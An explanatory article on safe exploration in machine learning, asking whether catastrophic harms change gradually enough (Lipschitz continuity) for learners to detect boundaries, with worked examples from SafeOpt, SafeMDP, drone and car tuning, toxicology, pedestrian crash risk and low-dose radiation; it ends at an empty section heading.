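# Whether catastrophic harms have smooth boundaries that learners can detect in advance

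## What it means for harm to have a smooth boundary

Safe exploration is the branch of machine learning that studies how to learn by trial when some trials would do unacceptable harm. The learner may be a robot, a vehicle on unfamiliar ground or a program that sets the strength of a medical treatment. It has data on the results of a few actions and must predict the results of all the others from them. Most methods assume that harm changes gradually from one situation to the next, so that a safe result is evidence about similar situations. A doctor who raises a dose a little at a time relies on the same assumption. Researchers disagree about whether it holds for the worst harms. This matters because a learner that wrongly relies on it may not get a second try.

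### Catastrophe and the failure of trial and error

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, use "catastrophe" for any irreparable harm, whatever its size, including a serious medical error or the crash of a single robotic vehicle. The size of a harm is separate from its permanence. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, classified harms by the number of people affected and by whether the harm is endurable or terminal. A car theft and a fatal crash can each affect one person, but only the crash is terminal. The thinning of the ozone layer affects everyone on Earth but is endurable. Catastrophe in the sense used here covers any terminal harm, whether it affects one person or the whole species.

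Bostrom also remarked that people acquired their attitudes to danger by trial and error, from recurring hazards such as poisonous foods, car accidents and epidemics. Learning algorithms work in much the same way, and theorists have mostly secured their good behaviour by assuming that every mistake is recoverable. Some assume that the learner periodically returns to its starting state. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives the example of a program that loses an Atari game and can play again, whereas a robot that drives off a cliff may be too badly damaged to learn from it. Others assume that the learner can get from any state of the world to any other. A less obvious approach is to score the learner only against what is still possible from its current state, so a learner that has made an irrecoverable mistake still counts as successful if it does as well as it can from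 there.

Without such assumptions the outlook is poor. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) considered agents whose performance eventually approaches the best still attainable in any environment a computer could simulate (any computable environment). Such an agent must keep trying everything forever. So unless the environment offers near-perfect reward forever, any given event will either happen or become permanently impossible for the agent to bring about. If that event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or so restricted that it could not destroy itself if it tried, which the paper calls incapacitation. The theorem doesn't specify when this happens, and it applies only to agents that rule out no computable environment beforehand. An agent with good grounds for ruling some out may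 escape the result, but its escape then depends on those grounds, which need to be identified.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) describes a much smaller version of this difficulty, called the "Heaven or Hell" problem. A learner must choose between two actions it has never tried. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the learner can't tell which is which until it has made its choice, which is permanent. Suppose it takes the left-hand action with probability p. It then goes to Hell with probability 1 − p if Heaven is on the left, and with probability p if Heaven is on the right. Whatever p is, at least one of these probabilities is a half or more, so no method can guarantee better odds than a coin toss.

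Plaut and colleagues group the ways around the problem into three types: assuming that errors are recoverable, giving the learner enough knowledge in advance, or letting it ask for help from a mentor who can show it what to do. None of these fully removes the need to reason from one situation to another. A learner with a mentor, for instance, still has to decide when a situation is unfamiliar enough to ask for help. To do that, it needs a way to judge which situations are similar, and some reason to think that similar situations are similarly dangerous.

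### Safety functions and how steep they are

A safety function is the usual way to make this precise. It gives each situation or action a score, with higher scores for safer ones. The designer picks a threshold, and anything that scores below it counts as unsafe. The boundary is the set of points where the function crosses the threshold.

*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) describes a learner that picks one action after another and sees a noisy measurement of each action's value, f(x). It must never pick an action whose value is below a threshold h, although it does not know f. In the paper's medical example, the actions were patterns of electrical stimulation for patients with spinal cord injuries, and the threshold was meant to rule out painful ones. Pain is not a catastrophe in the sense used here, but the mathematics is the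 same for both, and the designer has to decide what f measures. Sui and colleagues wrote that without assumptions about f this is "clearly a hopeless task", and the learner would not even know where to begin. They therefore gave it a few starting points known to be safe and assumed that f is smooth.

Yang, Zheng and Li (2026) argue in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* that a learner cannot manage with the starting points alone. They prove that once a learner has claimed all the territory it can prove safe, it can claim more only by narrowing down what might happen at some point outside that territory. Since all its data come from inside, they conclude that it can do this only if the environment is continuous in some form. This conclusion is closer to an observation than a theorem, and perhaps slightly too strong, because a known formula with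 a single unknown constant would also let the learner use data from inside to predict what happens outside, and such a formula need not be continuous. Still, a learner without some structure of this kind faces the Heaven and Hell problem at every step.

A harm can be continuous and still grow very quickly near its boundary. A function is continuous at a point if, for any tolerance, however small, there is some distance within which the function changes by less than that tolerance, but the definition doesn't say how short that distance may be. For example, if a car brakes at 8 metres per second squared towards a wall that is δ metres nearer than its stopping distance, it hits the wall at √(16δ) metres per second. The impact speed is 4 metres per second if the wall is one metre too near, and 0.4 if it is one centimetre too near. If harm is measured by impact speed, it is continuous, because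 the speed falls to zero as the shortfall does. But the speed rises by an average of 40 metres per second per metre of shortfall over the first centimetre and 400 over the first tenth of a millimetre, and this average increases without limit over shorter distances.

What a learner needs is a limit on the rate. A function is Lipschitz continuous if there is a fixed number L such that

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L · d(x, x′)

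for every pair of points x and x′, where d is the distance between them. The number L is the Lipschitz constant. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, gloss it as a bounded rate of change. Given L, one safe measurement certifies a whole neighbourhood. If the learner knows f(x′), then f(x) can be no lower than f(x′) − L · d(x′, x), and x is safe whenever that figure is at least h. In other words, everything is safe within a radius of (f(x′) − h) / L.

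Suppose a point measures 0.8 and the safety threshold is 0.5, a margin of 0.3. If the learner knows that the function falls by at most 0.1 per unit of distance, it can certify everything within 3 units as safe. If the limit is 1 per unit, the radius is 0.3 units. If the function may jump, no finite L is valid, and the learner can certify only the point itself. The actual function might be the same in all three cases, and the area might be safe well beyond these distances, but the learner can conclude less from the measurement with a weaker limit on how fast the function can fall.

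Measurement noise reduces the margin. Sui and colleagues subtract the possible measurement error before they apply the rule, so an error of 0.1 in the example cuts the 3 units to 2, and an error above 0.3 leaves no points that count as safe, not even the one just measured. Moving between two tested points also uses up margin, because the learner passes through everything in between. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) shows that if both points are exactly at the threshold, the path between them can cross it by as much as L times half the distance, so the planner has to keep that much margin in reserve. With L = 1 and the points one unit apart, safety could fall from 0.5 to zero on the way.

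The rule remains standard. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) applies it to a Mars rover that has to find out which ground it can cross, and adds the requirement that a safe path must lead both to a newly certified place and back from it. The paper assumes that the safety of the terrain is Lipschitz continuous with a known constant. Nearly all of the restriction comes from the constant being known, because the map is a grid with finitely many cells, and on such a grid every function is Lipschitz continuous for some L, even if the terrain has cliffs. If safety drops from 0.8 to 0.2 between two cells a metre apart, then L is at least 0.6 per metre. With the threshold at 0.5, a measurement of 0.8 then certifies at most half a metre, which does not reach the next cell.

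### What the number measures, and what counts as near

Whether harm is smooth depends partly on what we measure. In the braking example, no L is large enough to bound how quickly the speed of impact changes with the shortfall. The energy of the same impact is proportional to the square of the speed, so it grows linearly with the shortfall and does have a Lipschitz constant.

A more consequential choice is whether to measure a disaster's severity, its probability, or simply whether it happens. Whether it happens is a yes-or-no matter, so it jumps wherever it changes, but its probability may still vary gradually. For example, a car on a particular evening either stops in time or doesn't, but the chance that it stops falls gradually as speed rises, because grip and reaction times vary. Plaut and colleagues use probability in the 2024 paper. The payoff of each step is the chance of getting through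 it without catastrophe, and the learner's overall score is the product of those chances. Small risks therefore compound, and a chance of 0.999 per step over a thousand steps gives a score of about 0.37.

The drawback of using probability is that nobody observes it. A learner sees only whether a catastrophe occurred and perhaps, as Plaut and colleagues allow, an occasional close call. The probability also doesn't always change smoothly. They show that if every departure from the mentor's choice means certain disaster, the learner must make no mistakes, which is impossible even under otherwise favourable conditions. Some of the smoothness also comes from ignorance. Someone who knew the exact grip of the road that evening would put the chance of stopping at nearly one or nearly zero, and would see the jump again.

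The other choice is how to measure the distance between situations. Two meals that differ by a single ingredient are close if distance counts ingredients, but far apart if it reflects the danger to someone with a severe allergy. Plaut and colleagues note that distance need not be physical and can be measured over any set of features that describes the situation. This makes the assumption easier to satisfy, since there may well be some description in which danger changes slowly. But it can also make the assumption empty, because any abrupt change in harm becomes gradual if the situations on either side are declared far apart, and doing that requires already knowing where the change occurs.

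Even when smoothness holds, it is also less useful far from familiar situations. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2026) study a learner that can either act or abstain for a reward of zero. The reward for acting can fall without limit, but by at most L per unit of distance. They compare a world where this reward is 1 everywhere with one where it is 1 minus L times the distance from a familiar point. Both reward functions are Lipschitz continuous and agree at the familiar point, but with L = 1 and a situation 100 units away, acting earns 1 in the first world and −99 in the second. As in the Heaven or Hell example, a learner that meets only such remote situations has no safe way to find out which world it is in, although here it can abstain.

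### Three questions and five views

The smoothness of harm involves three questions. The first is whether harm changes gradually, which depends on the world and on the measure and distance chosen to describe it. The second is whether the learner knows how gradually harm changes. Murali and colleagues regard the Lipschitz constant as comparatively intuitive to estimate from data, but Fiedler and colleagues object that the data would have to come from trials that must already be safe. The third is whether there is a precursor, meaning something the learner can measure that changes before the learner reaches the boundary.

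Whether harm changes gradually is a separate question from whether a learner can detect it in advance. If the chance of a crash rises gradually from one in ten thousand trips to one in a thousand, a driver who makes a hundred trips at each risk level will most likely see no crashes and notice no change. Lake ice either holds a skater or breaks, with little in between, but anyone with a drill can measure its thickness before stepping onto it.

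There are roughly five views on these questions. The first is that most harm grows gradually, so a learner can expand its safe territory in small certified steps. Control theorists prefer to calculate the boundary in advance from a model of the system and design controls that keep the system away from it. A third view, opposed to both, is that catastrophe happens abruptly, as when an ecosystem passes a tipping point and its stable state disappears, so safe experience nearby proves very little. Others accept that the worst transitions are sudden but hold that many of them are preceded by warning signs. The last view is that safety should come from methods that do not assume smoothness.

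## The case that harm grows gradually

Harm across a population can grow gradually with dose even if each person has a sharp threshold. Suppose a poison does nothing to a person below some dose and kills above it. If everyone had the same lethal dose of 100 units, a dose of 99 would kill nobody and a dose of 101 would kill everybody. But people differ in weight, age and health. If their lethal doses follow a bell curve (a normal distribution) with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, a dose of 80 kills 2.3% of them, 90 kills 16% and 100 kills half.

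The spread of lethal doses determines how steep that slope is. If their standard deviation is σ, the death rate rises fastest at the mean lethal dose, by about 0.4/σ per unit of dose. This maximum slope is the curve's Lipschitz constant. It is 0.04, or four percentage points per unit, when σ is 10, and 0.4 when σ is 1. The constant grows without limit as σ approaches zero, and when σ is zero everyone dies at the same dose.

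Toxicologists rely on this pooling over individuals, though they disagree about how large its effect is. *State-of-the-Science Workshop Report* (White, Cote and colleagues, 2008) describes a meeting of 17 experts on how to estimate the effects of pollutants at very low doses. Most preferred to assume that harm across a population rises in a straight line from zero dose. They argued that people vary in sensitivity and that many are already ill or exposed to similar substances, so even a small added dose will push someone past their threshold. In their view, this smooths the population's curve and hides any thresholds that individuals have.

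Rhomberg, Goodman and colleagues (2011), in *Linear low-dose extrapolation for noncancer health effects is the exception*, reply that variation makes the curve broader but not straight. The effects of different causes of sensitivity multiply, so a threefold difference in how much of a chemical people absorb and a fivefold difference in how they break it down make a fifteenfold difference together. Many such factors produce a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the lethal dose follows a bell curve, and the death rate then flattens towards zero at low doses. In the poison example, a straight line from zero to the 16% at a dose of 90 would predict that a dose of 50 kills about 9% of people, while the bell curve gives about three in ten million. Still, both shapes are gradual, and each has a Lipschitz constant.

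Rhomberg and colleagues raise another objection, which is a bigger problem for the gradual view. Errors in measuring exposure can make a curve look smoother than it is. They describe simulations in which everyone had the same strict threshold for harm from air pollution, and risk rose steadily above it. Each person's exposure was estimated from a central monitoring station. With errors as large as those in real studies, the threshold disappeared and the curve looked straight. The same errors would make a sudden jump in risk look more gradual.

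### Chance and physical limits

Chance can smooth the risk to a single object in the same way. Consider an earth dam that will wash away if water flows over the top. Before each flood season, the operator decides how high to keep the reservoir. The season's worst flood then raises the water by an amount that varies from year to year, with a mean of 10 metres and a standard deviation of 2 metres. If the operator keeps the water 14 metres below the top, the chance of losing the dam that season is 2.3%. At 12 metres it is 16%, and at 10 metres it is 50%. The risk never changes by more than about 20 percentage points per metre.

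The calculation is the same as for the poison, except that the variation is between years instead of people. As with the car on a road of unknown grip, some of the smoothness comes from ignorance. If a forecast cut the uncertainty about the coming flood from 2 metres to 20 centimetres, a difference of 10 centimetres could change the risk by 20 percentage points.

Physical limits on how quickly energy, heat or damage can build up hold regardless of what anyone knows about them. A 10-kilowatt heater can warm a tonne of water by at most about 8.6°C an hour. An operator who reads 60°C therefore knows that the water can't boil for at least four and a half hours, provided nothing else is heating it. The operator can calculate this limit from the conservation of energy, without risking a boiling tank to find it.

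Fatigue cracks in metal are a more dangerous case. Each cycle of loading lengthens the crack slightly, by an amount that depends on the stress and the crack's length. In a standard model for steel, growth per cycle is roughly proportional to the length raised to the power 1.5. If a crack takes 80,000 cycles to grow from 1 millimetre to 25, it takes 50,000 to reach 4 millimetres, another 25,000 to reach 16, and only 5,000 to cover the rest. An inspector who checks every 5,000 cycles has many chances to find the crack before the part suddenly breaks. But harm stays at zero while the damage builds up, so a learner that records only whether the part has broken gets no warning.

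### Pedestrian deaths by impact speed

Monfort and Mueller (2024), in *A modern injury risk curve for pedestrian injury in the United States*, estimated how a pedestrian's risk of death rises with the speed of the vehicle that hits them. They analysed 202 crashes in which the front of a vehicle hit someone aged 16 or over. Investigators had estimated the impact speeds from evidence such as crash reconstructions and vehicles' data recorders. Severe crashes were over-represented in the records, so Monfort and Mueller weighted the cases to match the national mix of injuries. They then fitted a logistic regression, which here assumes that each extra kilometre per hour multiplies the odds of death by the same factor.

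*The relationship between impact speed and the probability of pedestrian fatality* (Hussain, Feng and colleagues, 2019) combined 20 earlier studies from six countries, and 15 of the studies covered deaths. On average, a pedestrian's odds of death rose by 11% for each extra kilometre per hour of impact speed.

| Risk of death | Impact speed, Monfort and Mueller | Impact speed, Hussain and colleagues |
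|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50 km/h | 37 km/h |
| 50% | 68 km/h | 59 km/h |
| 75% | 77 km/h | 69 km/h |
| 90% | 86 km/h | 80 km/h |

Monfort and Mueller's curve rises by about three percentage points per kilometre per hour at its steepest. Part of this smoothness comes from the method, because a logistic regression always produces an S-shaped curve, and Hussain and colleagues left out several studies from which they could not compute such a curve. But the S can be as steep as the data require. If everyone survived below 60 km/h and died above it, the fitted curve would be almost vertical. The gentle slope means that some people die at speeds that others survive, as expected when victims differ in age and vehicles differ in shape. A smaller jump, such as from 20% to 30%, could still go unnoticed in 202 crashes.

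Researchers agree more closely on the shape of the curve than on its position. Hussain and colleagues report that early studies estimated an 80 to 90% risk of death at 60 km/h, while a later review estimated about 20%. According to the review, the early estimates were too high because fatal crashes were more likely to enter the samples than minor ones, and the studies had not corrected for this. Only five of the 20 studies that Hussain and colleagues combined had used weights to correct for it, so their own risk estimates may also be somewhat high. A designer who set the safety threshold at a 10% risk of death would place the boundary at 37 km/h using one curve and 50 km/h using the other.

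The slope also depends on the vehicle. Monfort and Mueller found that between 24 and 56 km/h, the risk of serious injury or death rises from 9% to 52% for a median-height car and from 11% to 91% for a median-height pickup truck. Harm grows gradually for both, but a learner that had measured the slope with cars would badly underestimate the risk from pickups at higher speeds.

### Radiation and the dispute over a threshold

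The risks from low doses of radiation are much smaller. Richardson, Leuraud and colleagues (2023), in *Cancer mortality after low dose exposure to ionising radiation in workers*, followed 309,932 nuclear workers in France, Britain and the United States, whose employers had monitored their exposure with badges. By the end of the study 103,553 had died, 28,089 of them from solid cancers, a category that excludes leukaemia. The researchers compared workers of similar age, sex, country and employment history who had received different doses, and fitted the model

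death rate = baseline rate × (1 + βZ),

where Z is the worker's total dose in grays, the unit of absorbed radiation. They estimated β at 0.52, with a 90% confidence interval from 0.27 to 0.77. A worker with a total dose of 100 milligrays, about five times the average among exposed workers, would thus have a death rate from solid cancer about 5% above the baseline. A straight line fitted the data reasonably well, with some signs that the curve flattens at high doses.

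Researchers have long disputed whether the line relating radiation dose to harm continues down to zero or whether there is a threshold, a dose below which radiation does no harm. Yanch and Engelward (2012), in *DNA Damage after Continuous Irradiation*, point out that of 38 studies of exposed workers in a 2006 review, 18 found either no link with cancer deaths or fewer deaths among the more exposed. They also object that many such studies assumed a straight line through zero from the start, so excess deaths at high doses would imply some harm at low doses even if there were none. This objection is stronger than the count of 18 studies, which is weaker evidence than it looks because small studies of a small effect will often find nothing.

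Richardson and colleagues partly address this by analysing the low doses separately. Using only doses up to 50 milligrays, they still found that risk increased with dose, with β at 1.38 and an interval from 0.20 to 2.60. For doses up to 20 milligrays, the estimate was similar, at 1.30, but the interval was wider, from −1.33 to 4.06. A threshold in this dose range remains possible, because the interval includes a protective effect, no effect, and a risk per unit of dose several times the estimate for the whole group.

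The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission looked at a "go/no-go" system in 2026, after an executive order told it to consider definite limits. Under this system, radiation below a certain dose would count as safe. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), the commission rejected the idea because current evidence does not support such a line. Pappas (2026) reports in *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?* that it kept the straight-line model because there was no agreed replacement. But it proposed dropping the rule that operators must keep doses as far below the legal limits as they reasonably can. The commission calculated that exposure every year to the public limit of 100 millirem, roughly one milligray for this kind of radiation, would raise a person's lifetime risk of dying of cancer from 20% to 20.35%.

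Harm from radiation is gradual whether or not there is a threshold. If there is one, the curve is flat up to some dose and then starts to rise. It has a corner there but no jump, and it has a Lipschitz constant, as the straight line does. The dispute does show how hard a small gradual harm can be to detect, since 10.7 million person-years of observation have not settled what happens below 20 milligrays.

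### One world and few trials

Pooling also gives an observer early evidence. If a million people took the poison in the first example, a dose of 60 would kill about 30 and a dose of 70 about 1,350, so anyone raising the dose slowly would see deaths long before most people were in danger. But each of those deaths is irreparable, and so a catastrophe in the sense used here. Such a warning can prevent mass deaths, but it comes only after a few people have died, which is too late for a learner that must not cause even one death.

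A single worldwide event doesn't offer even that warning, because there is only one world and it has one threshold. We can still describe our uncertainty about the threshold with the same bell curve, but a level of 80 now means a 2.3% chance that everything is lost and a 97.7% chance that nothing happens. If nothing happens, there are no early casualties to warn us that the threshold is near.

Smoothing by chance does apply to a single system such as the dam, but measuring a small probability takes many trials. Surgeons face this problem with an operation that has never gone badly wrong. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend a simple rule: after n trials without the event, its probability could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence, if n is above 30.

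If each trial independently carries a risk p, the chance of n trials without an event is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%, since any larger risk would make a clean record less likely than that. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives the rule p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A hundred clean trials are therefore consistent with a risk as high as 3%, and lowering the limit to one in a million takes three million clean trials. The same arithmetic applies to forecasting rare behaviour in an AI model from a limited number of tests.

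These limits leave little room for inferring that one point is safe from trials at another. Suppose a learner may accept a 1% risk of disaster and knows that the risk rises by at most 4 percentage points per unit of dose, as in the poison example. After 300 clean trials at one dose, its upper limit on the risk there is 1%, so it can't raise the dose. After 600, the limit is 0.5%, which leaves room for another 0.5 percentage points of risk, or an eighth of a unit of dose. More trials at that dose could never justify a step of more than a quarter of a unit, and the learner would need a fresh run of trials after every step.

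Some statisticians consider the rule too pessimistic. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* objects that the pessimism compounds when people combine several such limits. If ten parts of a machine have each survived 300 trials, adding their limits gives a total risk of up to 10%, although all ten parts are very unlikely to have risks as high as their limits. This is a fair complaint when a doctor has to choose between treatments and needs a best estimate of each risk, but a learner that must avoid even one disaster has more use for an upper limit.

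For an event that can happen only once, the approximation no longer applies, but the exact formula with n equal to 1 gives 0.95, so one success is compatible with a risk of up to 95%. The inspector looking for fatigue cracks learns much more from one look, because anyone who finds a 4-millimetre crack can measure the damage directly before any part breaks.

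## The case for exploring in small certified steps

A learner can measure in each trial how much safety margin is left. In 2015 Sui and colleagues built SafeOpt, an algorithm that uses these measurements, and much of the later work on safe exploration extends it. SafeOpt starts from actions that are safe but may work poorly, and searches outwards for better ones. It needs no model of how the system works, and under its assumptions it limits the risk of even one unsafe trial during the whole search.

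### Moving along a line

Suppose the possible actions are points on a line and the safety threshold is zero. The learner knows that safety changes by at most 1 per unit of distance (L = 1), and its measurements are exact. It starts at x = 0 and measures a safety of 0.6, which certifies every action up to x = 0.6. The learner tries x = 0.6 and measures 0.4, which certifies everything up to 1.0. At 1.0 it measures 0.1, which certifies everything up to 1.1.

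The steps shrink as the learner nears the boundary. If safety keeps falling at 0.75 per unit, the rate between the last two measurements, it reaches zero at about x = 1.133. Each further step then covers three quarters of the remaining distance, so the learner can get arbitrarily close to the boundary without crossing it. If it had assumed L = 2, each step would have covered a smaller share of the remaining distance, but the steps would still have approached the same boundary. On a continuous line with exact measurements, overestimating L adds trials but doesn't shrink the region the learner can explore.

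Small certified steps can leave safe settings unexplored when the learner can choose only from separate settings, because the certified distance may not reach the next one, as on the rover's grid. The learner then stops short of the boundary, which is a better way for such a method to fail than crossing it.

### How SafeOpt chooses a trial

Real measurements contain errors, so SafeOpt uses a range of plausible values for each action. It gets this range from a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates an unknown function, with an uncertainty at each point. In this model, the values of nearby actions are correlated, and a formula called the kernel sets how quickly the correlation k fades with the distance d between actions. A common kernel is k = exp(−d²/2s²), where the designer chooses the length scale s.

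For example, suppose that before any trials the model predicts a value of zero everywhere, with a standard deviation of 1. After one exact measurement y, it predicts ky at distance d, with a standard deviation of √(1 − k²). The prediction becomes less certain farther from the measurement. If s is 1 and y is 0.6, the prediction is about 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.10 at a distance of 0.1, and 0.36 with a standard deviation of 0.80 at a distance of 1.

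In each round, SafeOpt calculates a lower bound l(x) and an upper bound u(x) for every action, √β standard deviations either side of the prediction. It keeps whichever of the old and new bounds are tighter, so the range for an action never widens. It then adds an action x′ to the safe set if some action x already in the set satisfies

l(x) − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h,

where h is the safety threshold. This is the rule from the line, with the lower bound in place of the exact value.

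SafeOpt next looks for two kinds of safe action worth trying. A potential maximiser might be the best safe action, because its upper bound is at least as high as the highest lower bound in the safe set. A potential expander could enlarge the safe set, because a value as high as its upper bound would certify at least one new action. An action can be both. SafeOpt tries whichever action in the two groups has the widest range.

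This example has two actions, again with L = 1 and a threshold of zero. The range is 0.55 to 0.65 at x = 0 and 0.2 to 0.7 at x = 0.5. Their lower bounds certify everything up to x = 0.7. Both actions are potential maximisers, because both upper bounds exceed 0.55, the higher of the two lower bounds. Only the action at 0.5 is an expander, since a value of 0.7 there would certify everything up to 1.2, while a value of 0.65 at x = 0 would certify nothing new. The action at 0.5 also has the wider range, so SafeOpt tries it next. It may have to repeat the trial several times before the lower bound rises enough to enlarge the safe set.

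### The guarantee and its limits

Sui and colleagues prove that SafeOpt is safe and finds a nearly optimal action under these assumptions:

- The function f is Lipschitz continuous, and the algorithm has a valid constant L.
- The squared norm of f in the kernel's function space, which measures how irregular f is by the model's own standard, is at most a known number B.
- Measurement errors average zero whatever has happened before, and never exceed a fixed size.
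- The starting set contains at least one action, and every action in it is safe.

The designer also chooses an acceptable failure probability δ and sets

β = 2B + 300 γ log³(t/δ),

where t is the number of the trial and γ is the most that t measurements could reveal about f. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every trial the algorithm ever makes is safe. In the same event, after a finite number of trials, the action with the highest lower bound is within ε of the best action that the learner could have reached, where ε is the designer's chosen accuracy.

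The probability δ covers the whole run, so a δ of 0.01 means at most a 1% chance of any unsafe trial, however long the search lasts. It accounts only for measurement error. The function f is fixed, and if it satisfies the assumptions, the algorithm can go wrong only if a series of misleading measurements produces a range that excludes the true value.

The second half of the guarantee covers only reachable actions. An action is reachable if a chain of steps leads to it from the starting set and each step satisfies the certification rule with ε subtracted from the true value. If a much better action lies beyond an unsafe gap, SafeOpt will never find it. It may also stop at a stretch that is safe by less than ε. Sui and colleagues point out that no algorithm could do better with the same information, so they compare SafeOpt with the best reachable action rather than the best action overall.

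The formula for β is very conservative. With δ at 0.05 and γ at only 1, β is about 45,000 by the tenth trial, which puts the bounds more than 200 standard deviations from the prediction. A learner with bounds this wide could hardly leave its starting point. Nearly everyone who has used SafeOpt on real equipment has therefore replaced the formula with a small fixed number, and Fiedler and colleagues object that this gives up the guarantee.

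### A drop between two measurements

The line example also shows what happens if the first assumption is false. The learner measured 0.6 at x = 0, 0.4 at x = 0.6 and 0.1 at x = 1.0. Suppose all three values stay the same, but safety drops to −5 in a narrow gap at x = 0.7. After the measurement at 0.6, the rule certifies everything up to 1.0, including the gap.

The outcome depends on how the learner moves. A rover has to drive through 0.7 to reach 1.0, so it falls in. A program that changes a setting can jump directly from 0.6 to 1.0, where it measures a safe value of 0.1. But its safe set still includes 0.7, so it may try that setting later. If safety instead stayed at −5 everywhere beyond 0.7, the jump to 1.0 would itself cause the disaster.

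The learner could not have predicted the drop from its earlier measurements, because all of them are consistent with L = 1. The theorem still holds, since it guarantees safety only if L is valid. A fall from 0.4 to −5 over a tenth of a unit requires an L of at least 54. With that value, the first measurement of 0.6 certifies about 0.011 units instead of 0.6. If safety declines steadily from 0.6 to 0.4 over the first stretch, the learner needs 66 steps to cover what it previously covered in one. It would then be safe from this drop, but a steeper one would require a larger L. Other knowledge can help. If the learner knew that safety only falls along the line, a safe result at 1.0 would rule out an unsafe gap at 0.7.

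### Getting back

SafeOpt treats each trial as separate, as when a doctor tries a treatment setting and can change it back the next day. But a robot starts each action from wherever the last one left it. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) extended the method to this case. A Markov decision process is a standard model in which each action takes the learner from one state to another. Turchetta and colleagues assumed that the learner knows in advance where each action leads, but not which states are safe.

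Their algorithm, SafeMDP, enters a new state only if three conditions hold. The certification rule must show that the state is safe, the learner must be able to reach it from states it has already cleared, and the learner must be able to return to those states through certified states only. The last condition rules out traps, such as a crater that a rover can safely drive into but can't climb out of, even if every state inside the crater is safe.

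The algorithm works much like SafeOpt. It picks the most uncertain state that might enlarge the safe set, takes the shortest certified path there, measures, and updates its model. Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner never visits an unsafe state and eventually explores everything it can safely reach, up to the chosen accuracy. Their assumptions are similar to SafeOpt's, except that the learner must also be able to travel safely between any two of its starting states.

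SafeMDP guided a simulated rover over a real height map of part of Mars, covering 120 by 70 metres in one-metre squares. The rover could climb slopes of up to 30°, and a safety threshold of 25° left a margin. The area had a hill too steep to climb and a crater with no way out. Within 525 rounds, SafeMDP explored more than 80% of the area it could safely reach, and it stayed out of the crater.

Turchetta and colleagues also removed parts of the algorithm to see what each contributed. Without the return condition, the rover soon reached a place with no safe path to its next target. Without the safety condition, it drove over the edge of the crater and eventually attempted a slope that was too steep. When it ignored expanders and measured wherever it was most uncertain, it stayed safe but explored only a small part of the area. These results come from a single map, and they fixed β at 2, well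 below what their theorem requires, a value meant to limit the risk in each round rather than over the whole run.

### Drones, cars and patients

SafeOpt has mainly been used in practice to tune controllers, the programs that turn a machine's sensor readings into commands. Engineers normally adjust a controller's settings by hand on the real machine, and a bad setting can wreck the machine. In *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016) automatically tuned the controller of a small four-rotor drone using Bayesian optimisation, a search method in which a statistical model guides each new trial.

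In one experiment, the drone had to move one metre sideways, and the algorithm adjusted two settings that determined how sharply the drone responded. Some of the possible settings were certain to cause a crash. The algorithm started with stable but slow settings and, over 30 flights, found settings that made the response much faster and smoother, without trying any unsafe ones.

Berkenkamp and colleagues used a simplified version of SafeOpt that dropped L and counted a setting as safe if the model's lower bound, two standard deviations below the prediction, was above the threshold. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) had already introduced this simplification. The simplified version still assumes smoothness, because the kernel's length scale determines how far the model extends a safe result. The designers chose the length scale before the flights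 and did not adjust it afterwards.

If the model is right, a margin of two standard deviations leaves a 2.3% chance that a setting exactly at the limit is unsafe. Thirty independent flights at that limit would have about a 50% chance of including an unsafe one. Most flights are well inside the limit, so the actual risk was lower, but the margin is still a much weaker guarantee than a small δ for the whole run.

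A second experiment, with a different controller, ended in a serious crash. Berkenkamp and colleagues had at first defined safety as accurate flying, so the algorithm moved towards settings that made the drone react more and more aggressively. The algorithm correctly kept accuracy above its threshold, but accuracy was the wrong measure of safety, because the same settings also amplified errors in the sensor readings until the drone lost control.

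Unstable drones tend to swing back and forth before they crash, so rotation speed is a precursor, but Berkenkamp and colleagues limited it to 0.5 radians per second only after a crash. With this limit, the algorithm stopped before it reached the dangerous settings. The team then tuned the drone for flying in a circle at 1 metre per second, and used the results to raise the speed safely to 1.8 metres per second.

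Menn, Pelizzari and colleagues (2025), in *Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control*, applied a related method to a full-sized self-driving car. Each trial was a lap of a test track with new settings for the steering controller. They report that the controller improved without the car leaving the track or breaking any other safety limit. Their version judges safety using only Lipschitz constants and a maximum measurement error. They also describe an earlier project that tuned a single setting on a race car, with some safety violations.

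Fiedler and colleagues list automated deep brain stimulation among the applications of SafeOpt. Sui and colleagues tested their original algorithm on recordings from rats with spinal cord injuries, which covered 351 stimulations with 126 arrangements of electrodes. SafeOpt safely explored a large part of the reachable arrangements, while a standard algorithm with no safety rule soon chose one below the safety threshold. Sui and colleagues ran a similar test on film ratings, with the average rating as the threshold. Starting from a film that one user had given a top score, SafeOpt recommended four others that the user had rated above the threshold, while the standard algorithm's fourth choice fell below it. Across all users, SafeOpt still occasionally made an unsafe recommendation.

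These applications involve only a few settings at a time. SafeOpt compares every candidate action, so two settings with 100 possible values each produce 10,000 candidates, and ten produce 10²⁰. Berkenkamp and colleagues also note that choosing a sensible statistical model becomes hard when there are many settings.

### Unreliable measurements and unpredictable movement

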